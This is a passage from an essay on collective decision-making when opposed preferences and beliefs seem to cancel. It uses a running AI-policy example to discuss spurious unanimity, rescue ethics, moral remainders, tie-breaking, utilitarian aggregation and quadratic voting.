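| Average of log odds | 4.8% | almost 0 |
| Separate evidence, both started at 10% | 2.2% | +0.5 |
| Separate evidence, both started at 5% | 4.6% | +0.04 |
| Separate evidence, both started at 1% | 20% | −3.2 |

In the last row, the pro-acceleration camp has learned nothing, so its estimate should carry no weight against the estimate of people who have learned something. A government must ask both camps how they reached their estimates to tell which row applies.

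### Agreement for opposite reasons

Differences of belief can also make two camps look less opposed than they are. Suppose nobody knows how regulators would enforce *conditional*. Lax enforcement would have the same result as *fast*, and strict enforcement the same result as *pause*. The pro-acceleration camp is 90% sure that enforcement will be lax, and the pro-caution camp is 90% sure that it will be strict, so both camps score *conditional* 0.9. It gets 81 points from the 90 voters, against 45 for each of the other two policies, and everyone would prefer it to a coin toss between those two.

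Yet the camps are exact opposites, because once the regulators act, one camp will get its first choice and the other its last. If both camps agreed on the chance of lax enforcement, their scores for *conditional* would add up to 1. At a 70% chance, for example, they would score it 0.7 and 0.3. The apparent gain from compromise comes entirely from their incompatible predictions about enforcement.

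Mongin uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on what to do but have conflicting reasons. His main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. Others love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives a grimmer example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

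In Mongin's view, an international organisation should not fund the bridge merely because of this agreement. If people's preferences matter because of the reasons behind them, the organisation has to consider those reasons, and it can't accept both groups' reasons at once. It may still decide that the bridge is a good idea, but it will then be siding with one group about what the bridge will do.

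A parliament need not reject a compromise just because people support it for conflicting reasons. Mongin separates the claim that a unanimous preference shows one option to be better from the democratic claim that citizens may enact what they agree on. He doubts that spurious agreement overturns the second claim. Legislators often pass a bill by leaving a phrase vague, and the country may be better off for it. But broad support for a vague AI bill is weak evidence that both camps would be content with the result. Before treating a high *m* as good news, a government should ask each camp what it expects *conditional* to mean in practice.

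### Keeping facts and values apart

One response is to settle the two kinds of disagreement separately. Forecasters could estimate the probabilities, voters could decide how much each outcome matters, and the government could then choose the policy with the highest expected value. But Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, prove that such a procedure can meet three apparently modest conditions only if it adopts one person's beliefs and ignores everyone else's. The first condition is that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. The second is that the group shares any belief that all its members share. The third is that the group never chooses one option when everyone prefers another.

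The enforcement example shows how the conditions conflict. If the group gives the two camps' values equal weight, *fast* and *pause* are each worth ½ to the group. *Conditional* always ends up as one or the other, so it is also worth ½, whatever the group believes about regulators. A coin toss between *fast* and *pause* is worth ½ as well. If the coin toss came with a tiny extra benefit, the group would choose it, even though all 90 people would much rather have *conditional*.

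The theorem looks less alarming if Mongin is right, because the unanimous preference that the group overrides is spurious. Mongin points out that the impossibility disappears if unanimity binds the group only when people agree about both the probabilities and the utilities. He doesn't fully endorse even this restricted principle, because it still implies that if everyone considers one event likelier than another, the group must too, and the urn example shows that this can be wrong. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler also avoid the impossibility by adapting the unanimity condition, and arrive at simple averages of both utilities and beliefs. Dietrich arrives at geometric averages of beliefs, so the theory does not settle which average a government should use.

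### More weight for the better forecasters

Another option is to respect every unanimous preference and give up the separation of facts from values. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two parties building a machine that will act for both. They have different values and beliefs, and each knows what the other believes but is not persuaded. Critch asks which policies would be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy could make one party better off without making the other worse off, by each party's own estimate.

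Such a policy must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also shift weight, over time, towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. At each step the machine maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the parties' starting weights, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities of the machine's observations so far under each party's beliefs, and E₁[U₁] and E₂[U₂] are the utilities each party now expects for itself. If the parties share beliefs, the weights never change, and the machine maximises a weighted sum of their utilities.

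Suppose the two AI camps start with equal weights. The pro-acceleration camp thinks there is a 2% chance of a serious AI accident within two years, and the pro-caution camp thinks there is a 30% chance. If the accident happens, the weights shift to 30 to 2 in favor of the pro-caution camp, which then has 94% of the total. If it doesn't, they shift to 98 to 70 in favor of the pro-acceleration camp, which then has 58%. The pro-caution camp loses less weight without an accident than the pro-acceleration camp loses with one, because the pro-caution camp also thought there would probably be no accident.

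If the camps share the same values, this is a sensible way to find out who is right. It amounts to taking a simple average of their probabilities, then raising or lowering each camp's weight according to its record. It also removes the inconsistency between 30% and 37% in the earlier example. The news fits the pro-caution camp's beliefs better, so that camp's weight rises and the new average is 37%.

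If the camps have different values, the rule is harder to accept, because the better forecasters also get more of what they want. Predicting an accident correctly doesn't obviously entitle people to have their values prevail. Critch answers that the parties would agree to this in advance, because each expects to be the better forecaster.

In one example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each of them expects 27 units, so both prefer this to splitting the cake.

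This is another case of spurious unanimity. For any single probability that the cake will look red, the bet gives Alice and Bob a combined expected utility of 30, whereas splitting the cake gives them a combined 40. Someone who was responsible for both of them and could compare their utilities would split it. Critch's theorem is therefore more useful for describing what two parties would agree to than for advising a government that is supposed to look after both. Critch doesn't offer it as a standard of fairness, and notes that a policy of serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto optimal.

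### What the polls measure

Opinion polls are the main evidence about these disagreements outside the example, but they mostly don't measure how people rank the options. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, most American adults said that AI was developing too quickly (the margin of error was 2.9 points). They included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, so the two camps are not simply the two parties. But someone who gives that answer could rank either *pause* or *conditional* first. They might even prefer *fast* if they distrust the government more than the technology.

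The same poll asked what the government should prioritise. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. So at least about three in ten said both. These people would not fit easily into either camp, and there may be enough of them to make *conditional* popular, though the poll let people rate both goals as important without choosing between them.

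The size of the gap between the two sides also depends on the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys, all of which recruited their respondents at random:

- In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The first two answers got 52% and 9%, and 37% took the middle one.
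- In March, Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good.

If opposed answers cancel one for one, negative answers lead by 43 points in Pew's survey and 21 in Quinnipiac's. The surveys differ in several ways, so the middle option may not explain the whole gap. But Roser finds that many people choose a middle answer when they are offered one, and that fewer then report a positive view. Whoever writes the question therefore partly decides how many opposed answers there are to cancel.

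Roser also has some evidence about strength of feeling. In an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. This suggests that the strongest feelings are mostly negative, which is a reason to doubt that the average critic and the average enthusiast have equally strong views. But the survey measures how bad people think AI is, not how much they would give up to change the policy.

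The polls also don't separate facts from values very well. In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is a risk, which is probably true. But somebody who put the risk at 1% and somebody who put it at 20% could both be "somewhat concerned", even though they want opposite policies in the worked example.

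Outside the United States, opinion is much more positive. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism outweighed concern, although worry was high in Western countries. In 34 of the 37, more adults felt positive about AI than negative, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). But *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that a Pew survey, also of 37 countries and published within a week of Gallup's, found pessimism when it asked about jobs and inequality.

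Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports the closest thing to an even split. Across 32 countries, almost as many people say that AI makes them nervous as say that it makes them excited. Many people feel both, so they don't divide into the two equal camps of the running example. Someone who is both excited and nervous has no exact opposite whose preferences would cancel theirs, and may well have a clear view about policy, such as wanting the benefits of AI with strict limits on its most dangerous uses.

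## What remains when equal claims conflict

Suppose two people want opposite things, have equally much at stake, and agree about all the facts. Philosophers have studied such conflicts mainly through cases in which a rescuer can't save everyone, usually in terms of claims instead of preferences. In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé say that someone has a **claim** against a burden, such as death or paralysis, if they have an interest in avoiding it. Equal claims that cancel are gone, so anything left over can decide the matter, whereas claims that only balance are still in force and the rescuer has yet to answer them.

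### Taurek's case against counting

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher John Taurek (1977) imagines owning a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and each of the other five needs a fifth. Most people think the five should get it. If claims cancelled one for one, David's would offset one of theirs, and the remaining four would favor saving the five. But Taurek sees no duty to save the five. If all six were strangers, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

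Anyone who tells David that five deaths are worse than one has to say for whom they are worse. They are worse for each of the five, but David's death is worse for David, and nobody loses five lives. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire before saving one, because together they are worth more. But he thinks concern for people is concern for what each of them stands to lose, and these losses don't add up to a bigger loss for anyone, just as many people's mild headaches don't give anyone a migraine.

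Taurek also argues from what David may do. If David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging the five, so another owner may take David's side and give it to him. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, applies this reasoning to a choice between one stranger's arm and another stranger's life. The first stranger may save his own arm, and by Taurek's reasoning a bystander's duty must be the same as his, so the bystander has no duty to save the life. Taurek accepts this conclusion. Parfit asks whether the stranger and the bystander differ, and one obvious difference is that only the stranger would lose an arm. The argument from what David may do is therefore weak, but the argument about whose loss it is does not depend on it.

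Public resources are different, as Taurek recognises. If a volcano threatens many people at the north end of an island and a few at the south, a Coast Guard captain may well have a duty to go north. The ship belongs to all the islanders, and they could have agreed in advance to save the larger group, since none of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted and the policy gave each the best chance of rescue. But if most of them live in the north and a few in the south, the southerners know the policy would put the northerners first, and the argument no longer works.

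A government choosing an AI policy is in the captain's position, but the voters are more like islanders who know where they live. The pro-caution camp is a minority when the choice is between *fast* and *pause*, so its members can't see majority rule on this issue as their best chance of getting their way. They might accept it because they expect to win on other issues. Taurek considers a similar defence of the captain, that everyone's gains and losses may even out over many decisions, but he calls the subject a "mare's nest" and doesn't pursue it.

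### Kamm's balancing argument

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have tried to show that the larger group should win even if nobody adds up losses. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, examines their argument with a case in which Alan needs all of some medicine, and Bob and Christine need half each. It goes roughly as follows:

1. If only Alan needs the medicine, the rescuer must give it to him.
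2. If Bob needs it too, and the rescuer can save only one of them, their equal claims balance and the rescuer may save either.
3. If Christine then joins Bob's side, her equal claim must make a difference, because otherwise the rescuer would decide as if she weren't there.
4. Alan's claim offsets Bob's and nothing offsets Christine's, so her claim breaks the tie and the rescuer must save her and Bob.

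The reasoning resembles the proof of majority rule that removes opposed voters in pairs. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, traces the third step to positive responsiveness, May's condition that one extra vote breaks a tie. Kamm presents this as part of treating people equally, but a two-thirds rule gives every voter the same power and still violates the condition. A unanimity rule does too. Muñoz compares it to Taurek's view because no majority can outvote a single opponent. Under unanimity, people have less power to break ties but more power to create them.

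Doggett adds that Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view, since a rescuer who saves Bob must now save her too. On that view, her presence doesn't rule out saving Alan, but Kamm and Scanlon can't object to this without assuming what they set out to prove.

The fourth step depends on what "offsets" means. On one reading that Doggett considers, Alan's and Bob's claims literally cancel, so neither gives the rescuer any reason to act. But if equal claims always cancelled, there would be no reason to save either man when only Alan and Bob were in danger, which is plainly wrong. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of this reading has to say that the claims cancel only when Christine is in danger too, and it is hard to see why her illness should remove the reason to save Bob.

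It is more natural to say that all three claims survive, and that Bob's and Christine's together outweigh Alan's. But then the argument adds claims up after all. Otsuka (2000) made this objection in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, and Brooks (2002) quotes and supports it in *Saving the Greatest Number*. Bob's claim alone only ties with Alan's, and so does Christine's. Hers tips the balance only "in combination with" his, so the argument appeals to the claim of a group. This is awkward for Scanlon, whose moral theory tests principles by the objections individuals could raise, considered one at a time.

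Scanlon defends the argument by saying that Alan has no complaint, since the rescuer fully considered his claim when setting it against Bob's and has no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" by holding a lottery. That may show Alan was treated fairly, but it doesn't show that the argument avoids combining claims. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) quotes Scanlon's later remark that the part of his book about aggregation had seemed to him the least satisfactory.

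Iwao Hirose answers Otsuka with another of Kamm's arguments. Saving only Bob would be exactly as good as saving only Alan, because it shouldn't matter who survives. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving only Bob, since it is better for Christine and worse for nobody. So saving Bob and Christine is also better than saving only Alan, and we can reach this conclusion without adding one person's claim to another's. Brooks objects that saving only Bob isn't one of the rescuer's options, but we can compare outcomes that nobody can bring about. Muñoz makes the better objection that the argument treats Alan and Bob as interchangeable, like two banknotes. If saving each is good in its own way, an outcome could be better than saving only Bob without being better than saving only Alan.

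Refusing to combine different people's claims can produce circular preferences. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka imagines four people who have lost the use of all their limbs, and a rescuer with three pills. One pill would restore both arms to any of the first three people, and extra pills would not help them. The fourth person would regain one limb with each pill. If the fourth person is due to get all three pills, a rescuer who compares claims one against one will prefer to move the pills one at a time to each of the others, because two limbs matter more than one. But when the rescuer compares the final outcome directly with giving all three pills to the fourth person, the same method favours the fourth person, who has three limbs at stake while each of the others has two.

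### The small-improvement test

We can test whether opposed commitments cancel by slightly strengthening one of them. If +1 and −1 add up to 0, adding 0.01 to one side should settle the matter. Likewise, if two options are exactly equal in value, even a small improvement to one makes it better than the other. If a small improvement doesn't settle the choice, the options weren't exactly equal.

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) applies this idea to preferences. It describes someone who has no preference between A and B, prefers a slightly improved A to the original, but still has no preference between the improved A and B. Such a person is "insensitive to mild sweetening". In an example from *Hard Choices Made Harder*, somebody is torn between a skiing trip and a beach holiday, and adding twenty dollars to either doesn't settle the choice, as it would for someone who was indifferent.

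Joseph Raz used a test of this kind to identify incommensurable options, where neither is better and the two are not equally good. Ruth Chang, whose view Muñoz adopts on Taurek's behalf, says that some such options are "on a par" and can still be compared. A big enough bonus can then settle the choice. For example, many people who can't decide between skiing and the beach would choose the beach if it came with $20,000.

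Kamm's best-known case applies the test to lives. A rescuer can either save one person, or save another and also cure a third person's sore throat. Many philosophers think the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives, and that the rescuer should toss a coin. If they are right, the two claims to life do not cancel as +1 and −1 do.

They might be right for either of two reasons. The first is that the two lives are on a par. The second, from Bourguignon and Mossé, applies even if the lives are exactly equal in value. When two claims tie, each person still has a claim to a fair procedure, which here means a 50% chance of living. Choosing whom to save on the basis of the sore throat would take that chance away from one of them, and no number of sore throats is worth a 50% chance of life. Saving someone from paralysis in one leg might be, which would explain Kamm's view that it can break a tie between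 two deaths even though it could never outweigh a death.

The two explanations have different implications when a fair procedure is impossible. Suppose the rescuer must act at once and has no way to choose at random. If the sore throat failed to break the tie only because it was too minor to justify denying someone a fair chance, it can now break the tie. If the lives are on a par, it still need not. Curing the sore throat seems harmless here, which favours the fairness explanation, though not everyone will share that reaction.

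Others would let the bonus decide from the start. Doggett discusses a version in which the bonus is saving Helga's finger. Doggett thinks the rescuer may still save the person on the other side, but also sets out Helga's case, which is that someone will die whatever the rescuer does, but nobody has to lose a finger. If Christine's claim to life can join Bob's, Kamm has to explain why Helga's claim to a finger can't join the claim of the person on her side, and how large a loss must be before it counts. Doggett suspects that people call a loss large enough only after deciding that it should settle the matter.

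Suppose that 45 people want *fast*, 45 want *pause*, and the government has no other options. The bill for *pause* happens to save the civil service twenty hours of paperwork. If the two camps' claims cancel exactly, the government should choose *pause* because of the paperwork. A member of the pro-acceleration camp whose relative may die waiting for a treatment could reasonably find this insulting. Helga's argument has a parallel here too, because 45 people will lose either way and only *pause* saves the twenty hours. But the pro-acceleration camp can answer that it had a claim to an even chance, and that twenty hours of paperwork is not a good enough reason to take that chance away. This answer would be much less convincing if *pause* also saved five hundred lives in some unrelated way.

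### What the losing side can still claim

A claim may also survive the decision. In the 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", Bernard Williams compared conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs. Someone who finds that two of their beliefs conflict and concludes that one is false has no reason to keep holding it, but someone who has to break one of two promises has still made both. The surviving claim is often called a **moral remainder**, and it can give the person reason to feel regret, explain themselves, or make amends. Fives (2024) says that Williams's view contrasts most sharply with modern moral theories in Williams's reading of Aeschylus' *Agamemnon*, in which the king sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. On that reading, even if Agamemnon had no better option, it would be monstrous of him to feel that the matter was closed.

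This helps explain why cancelling is much easier to accept for opposed votes about a fact. When those votes cancel as evidence, the mistaken voters lose nothing they had a claim to. Opposed votes about values are different if each side could lose something it is entitled to care about.

Regret alone doesn't prove that the losers have a claim on anyone. A rescuer who saves Bob and Christine may be very sorry about Alan without having wronged him. A government is different because, like the captain, it acts with resources that belong to the losers too. Taurek says a captain who goes south would have to justify that choice to the people left in the north, and that personal preference wouldn't be enough. Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* similarly describes the idea that a rescuer's decision should respect everyone with a claim, including those who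 are not saved. For AI policy, this might mean paying for independent safety tests if *fast* wins, or for other medical research if *pause* does.

A sceptic can reply that moral remainders only affect what a government should do after it chooses. If it would owe the losing camp just as much either way, that gives it no reason to prefer either policy. This is correct if the policies are fixed. But a government can also foresee what it will owe and provide for it in the bills. *Fast* with a well-funded testing programme is a different option from *fast* alone, and some members of the pro-caution camp might rank it above *conditional*. Moral remainders don't break ties, but they are a good reason to look for options that leave the losers with less to complain about.

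### Ways to settle a tie

A coin toss suits the view that both claims survive. Bourguignon and Mossé follow John Broome in holding that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims that can't both be met should get equal chances. Someone who thinks the claims have cancelled could also toss a coin, but only as a way to choose, and should be equally happy to pick the policy that comes first alphabetically. *Fast* would then beat *pause*, and the pro-caution camp could object that its policy never had a chance. Taurek's position is less strict because, as Muñoz points out, he thinks a coin toss best expresses equal concern for everyone but doesn't say it is obligatory.

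When the camps are unequal, some philosophers prefer a weighted lottery, which would give *fast* a 55% chance against *pause* in the running example. A person torn between two moral theories could likewise give each a chance that matches its probability. Scanlon rejects weighted lotteries for rescues because he thinks the extra people are a reason to save the larger group, not merely to improve its odds.

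If the camps take turns, the side that loses today gets priority next time. This makes sense only if the losing side's claim survives the decision instead of being cancelled out. But turns are hard to arrange for a single large policy. A country that alternated between *fast* and *pause* every two years might lose most of the benefits of both, and a catastrophe during a fast period could prevent the other camp from ever getting its turn. Taking turns across different issues is more practical, if the camps are stable enough that someone can track what each is due.

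Keeping the default treats the opposing claims as gone, leaving nothing to justify a change. In the rescue cases, nobody recommends this because the default is that everyone dies. In politics it is more tempting, but it can give one side its first choice without even a coin toss. A government might defend the default by saying that changing the law is costly and upsets people's plans. These are real reasons, but they give one side an advantage, so the government has to show that they matter enough to deny the other side an even chance.

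Letting even the smallest bonus decide implies that the claims have cancelled completely. In a vote between *fast* and *pause*, the bonus is the ten uncommitted voters, who all prefer *fast*. Their ballots are the same however much they have at stake. If they have as much at stake as the people in the two camps, they are in Christine's position, and Kamm's argument lets them decide. If they hardly care which policy wins, their preference is closer to the sore throat, and letting it decide makes 45 people who care a great deal lose an even chance.

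## Strength of preference and quadratic voting

A government could count how much people care as well as how many there are, so that the ten uncommitted voters don't settle a matter they hardly care about. Suppose each member of the pro-acceleration camp has a stake of 1 in the choice between *fast* and *pause*, and each of the ten has a stake of 0.1. *Fast* then has a total of 46 from its 55 supporters. *Pause* has only 45 supporters, but it wins if they each care just over 2% more than members of the pro-acceleration camp. On this view, two sides cancel when their total stakes are equal, even if one side has far more people.

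The political scientist Robert Dahl called this the "problem of intensity" in 1956. According to Casella and Sanchez's *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (2017), Dahl thought that an intense minority should be able to defeat an indifferent majority, but saw no realistic way to arrange this, partly because intensity is so hard to observe. Supermajority rules and judges who protect rights are familiar substitutes. Posner and Weyl's *Voting Squared* (2015) argues that these all work poorly, for example by creating gridlock.

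### Adding up utilities

Utilitarians add up everyone's utility and choose the policy with the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known formal argument for this in 1955. He assumed that each person chooses between gambles by maximising expected utility, that society does the same using the same probabilities, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. These assumptions imply that society ranks options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. If society also prefers anything that is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight is positive.

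Suppose, for example, that two voters, one from each camp, both score *conditional* ½. A coin toss between *fast* and *pause* is also worth ½ to each of them, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and *conditional*. Society must then be indifferent too, so it can't rank *conditional* above the coin toss for sparing one of them a total defeat. Similar reasoning about other gambles rules out every formula except a weighted sum.

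The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this leaves no room for fairness. If *fast* and *pause* are equally good for society, a society that maximises expected utility must consider a coin toss between them as good as simply imposing *fast*. Anyone who thinks the losing camp had a claim to an even chance has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions, and Diamond rejected the one about how society evaluates gambles.

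Another objection is that Harsanyi's utilities come from people's choices between gambles. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), the economist Eric Maskin points out that attitudes to risk differ from strength of preference. A member of the pro-caution camp might score *conditional* 0.9 because they hate risk, even if they don't think *conditional* is nearly as good as *pause*. Maskin doubts that attitudes to risk should matter in an election, where the options are candidates rather than lotteries. The case for counting attitudes to risk is stronger in AI policy, because *fast*, *conditional* and *pause* are all gambles.

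A policy can also have the highest total utility while harming a few people badly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Si, 2026) derives methods of aligning AI systems that maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any person or group. Under such a limit, two camps with equal totals might not cancel, because one policy could harm many people slightly while the other ruined a few people's lives.

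### Putting people on one scale

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. Doubling all of someone's utilities wouldn't change their choices, so choices can't show that one person cares twice as much as another. People do often make rough comparisons, as when they agree that a death matters more than a sore throat. But neither camp is likely to accept the other's estimate of how much each has at stake.

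One way to avoid the argument is to give everyone the same scale, from 0 for the outcome they like least to 1 for the one they like best. Casella and Sanchez mention a 1999 result by Dhillon and Mertens that only this method, known as relative utilitarianism, satisfies a particular set of attractive axioms. But if the only options are *fast* and *pause*, everyone's stake is 1, and adding up utilities gives the same result as counting how many people prefer each option. Differences in strength appear only if the scale also covers other things people care about.

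Suppose a country must settle ten yes-or-no issues, one of which is AI policy. Pro-caution voters care only about AI policy, while pro-acceleration voters care equally about all ten issues. If everyone's range runs from 0 to 1, a pro-caution voter has a stake of 1 in AI policy and a pro-acceleration voter has a stake of 0.1. The 45 single-issue voters would then outweigh any group of fewer than 450 opponents.

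Another method, which some philosophers propose for comparing moral theories, scales everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how far a person's utilities typically lie from their average. If every combination of decisions on the ten issues counts equally, this variance is proportional to the sum of the person's squared stakes. A single stake of 1 gives a sum of 1, so ten equal stakes must each be 1/√10, or about 0.32, to give the same sum. The 45 single-issue voters would now outweigh up to 142 opponents.

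Both methods therefore favour people who care about only one issue, though equal variance favours them less. This is partly fair, because those people give up any say on the other nine issues. But both methods assume that everyone has an equal stake in politics as a whole. Someone with a mild opinion about AI and no opinion about anything else would get the same weight on AI as someone whose life depended on it.

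### What a ranking shows about strength

Maskin argues that ranked ballots already contain a little evidence about intensity. His argument concerns Arrow's condition of **independence of irrelevant alternatives**, under which the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Suppose 45% of voters rank three options in the order x, z, y, and the other 55% rank them y, x, z. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the Borda totals per hundred voters are 245 for x, 210 for y and 145 for z. If the 45% had ranked them x, y, z instead, y would have won by 255 to 245. Every voter ranks x and y in the same order in both cases, so the Borda count violates Arrow's condition.

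Like Dummett, Maskin considers this a strength of the Borda count, because voters who rank z between x and y probably see a bigger gap between x and y than voters who rank them side by side. If a voter's utilities for the three options are 10, 6 and 1, the gap between x and y is 9 when z is in the middle and 4 or 5 when x and y are next to each other. An observer who knows of no difference between the options considers every assignment of these utilities equally likely, and so expects a larger gap when z is in between. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies both some undemanding axioms and a version of Arrow's condition relaxed just enough to let the number of options between x and y matter.

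In the running example, this suggests that the ten uncommitted voters have less at stake in the choice between *fast* and *pause* than the 90 members of the two camps. The ten rank those policies next to each other, while the 90 all put *conditional* between them. But the inference is weak, because one of the ten might think *pause* would be a disaster and the other two policies nearly equally good. It also assumes that the observer knows of no difference between the options, but *conditional* is plainly a compromise between the other two. Reversed ballots still cancel on Maskin's view, because both voters rank the same option in the middle.

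In Maskin's first case, the Borda count chooses x over y, although 55% of voters prefer y and 45% prefer x. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan try to measure whether such a result is justified. They score majority rule by how much it overrides the side with more intense preferences, inferring intensity from Borda points, and score Borda by how much it overrides the larger side. Their version of Borda gives two points to a voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the third, so with 100 voters x leads y by 145 to 110. Majority rule overrides that 35-point lead, which is 24% of x's total. Borda overrides y's lead of ten voters, which is 18% of the 55 who prefer y. Borda does less damage here, but Nitzan and Nitzan find that majority rule does less on average.

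These measures are rather arbitrary. Awarding three, two and one points never changes a Borda ranking, but it reduces the loss from majority rule in Maskin's case from 24% to 14%, which makes majority rule look better. A fair comparison needs direct evidence of how strongly people feel.

### How quadratic voting works

Quadratic voting is meant to provide that evidence by making voters give up credits to buy votes. Casting *v* votes on one question costs *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and three cost 9.

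Suppose a voter values getting their preferred outcome at *u* credits and thinks each vote they buy has a probability *p* of changing the result. Buying *v* votes then brings an expected gain of *puv* and costs *v*². An extra vote adds *pu* to the gain and about 2*v* to the cost, so the voter should buy votes until 2*v* = *pu*, or *v* = *pu*/2. If *p* is the same for everyone, each person buys votes in proportion to their stake *u*, and the side with the larger total stake wins.

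In a hypothetical vote, ten people with a rare disease want an exemption from safety rules for an AI system that might help them, 45 people mildly oppose the exemption, and nobody else minds. The exemption is worth 1,000 credits to each of the ten, and stopping it is worth 200 to each opponent. If *p* is 1%, each of the ten buys five votes for 25 credits, and each opponent buys one vote for 1 credit. The ten win by 50 votes to 45, which is right if the aim is to maximise total utility, because their stakes total 10,000 credits and their opponents' total 9,000.

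Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price produces the right result for every set of stakes and every value of *p*, provided all voters agree on *p*. The table shows the votes the ten would cast under different prices if each of the 45 still cast one.

| Price of *v* votes | Ten people with 5 times the stake | Ten people with 4 times the stake | The 45 opponents |
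|---|---|---|---|
| *v* to the power 1.5 | 250 | 160 | 45 |
| *v*² | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| *v*³ | 22 | 20 | 45 |
| One vote each | 10 | 10 | 45 |

The ten should win if their stakes are five times as large and lose if they are four times as large. Only the quadratic price produces both results. With a price closer to a constant amount per vote, the most intense voter comes closer to deciding the outcome alone, while a steeper price brings the result closer to one person, one vote.

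Equally strong opponents cancel out under quadratic voting, but they still spend credits. If each member of the two AI camps buys three votes, *fast* and *pause* get 135 votes each, and the 90 voters spend 810 credits in total. If each had bought one vote, the two camps would still have tied, and spent only 90 credits. But no individual has a reason to cut back alone, and rival campaign donors face the same problem. If people can also use their credits on other questions, the two camps lose some influence over those questions to people who didn't vote on AI.

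Quadratic voting also doesn't stop a very weak preference from breaking a tie. If the ten uncommitted voters each buy a tenth of a vote for *fast*, it wins by 136 to 135. Anyone who thinks a sore throat shouldn't decide which of two people lives may also think these weak preferences shouldn't decide the vote.

### When the theory holds

The derivation assumes that everyone has the same *p*, which isn't quite true of rational voters. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), Lalley and Weyl drop this assumption and ask how such voters would behave. Each voter knows their own stake but not anyone else's, and the stakes are drawn independently from a bounded distribution that everyone knows. Voters care only about the result and their credits, and a nearly tied vote produces something between the two outcomes. Under these conditions, the share of possible welfare that quadratic voting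 loses shrinks to zero as the electorate grows.

If the average voter prefers *fast*, its supporters expect to win and buy few votes. But if they buy too few, a single opponent with a huge stake could find it worthwhile to overturn the result alone. Lalley and Weyl show that when a close result counts almost as a clear win, there is always some chance that such an extremist exists, but that chance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the electorate. If stakes balance on average, which is the closest case to two equal camps, nearly everyone buys votes in proportion to their stake. Each voter also buys fewer votes as the electorate grows, about a tenth as many when there are 10,000 times as many voters.

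These assumptions may not hold in a national vote, where *p* is so small that most people probably vote for some reason other than the chance of changing the result. They may still cast votes in proportion to how strongly they feel, but the proof doesn't establish that they will. Their stakes may also not be independent, for example if half the country reads the same frightening story about AI. In their 2018 article, Lalley and Weyl cite an approximate analysis by Weyl in which the losses are usually small, even allowing for collusion and voters who are not perfectly rational. But according to an entry on *Quadratic Voting* at Progress.org, Goodman and Porter conclude that quadratic voting gives the best policy only under restrictive conditions.

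### Tests on real voters

Casella and Sanchez tested quadratic voting on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for California's 2016 ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual teaching, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. The researchers recruited 647 Californians online, asked how they would vote, and had them divide 100 points among the propositions by importance. Half then used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2. The other half used storable votes, a system in which people can move votes from one decision to another without reducing their total weight. In this version, each person had one ordinary vote on each proposition and one bonus vote to use on any of them.

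No result changed in either group. In the quadratic group, the immigration proposal lost by 136 to 130 when each person had one vote and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting, so the two sides nearly cancelled. Casella and Sanchez then drew 10,000 random electorates from each group's answers to see what would happen more generally. They scored each method on a scale where choosing at random gets 0% and always choosing the side with more points gets 100%.

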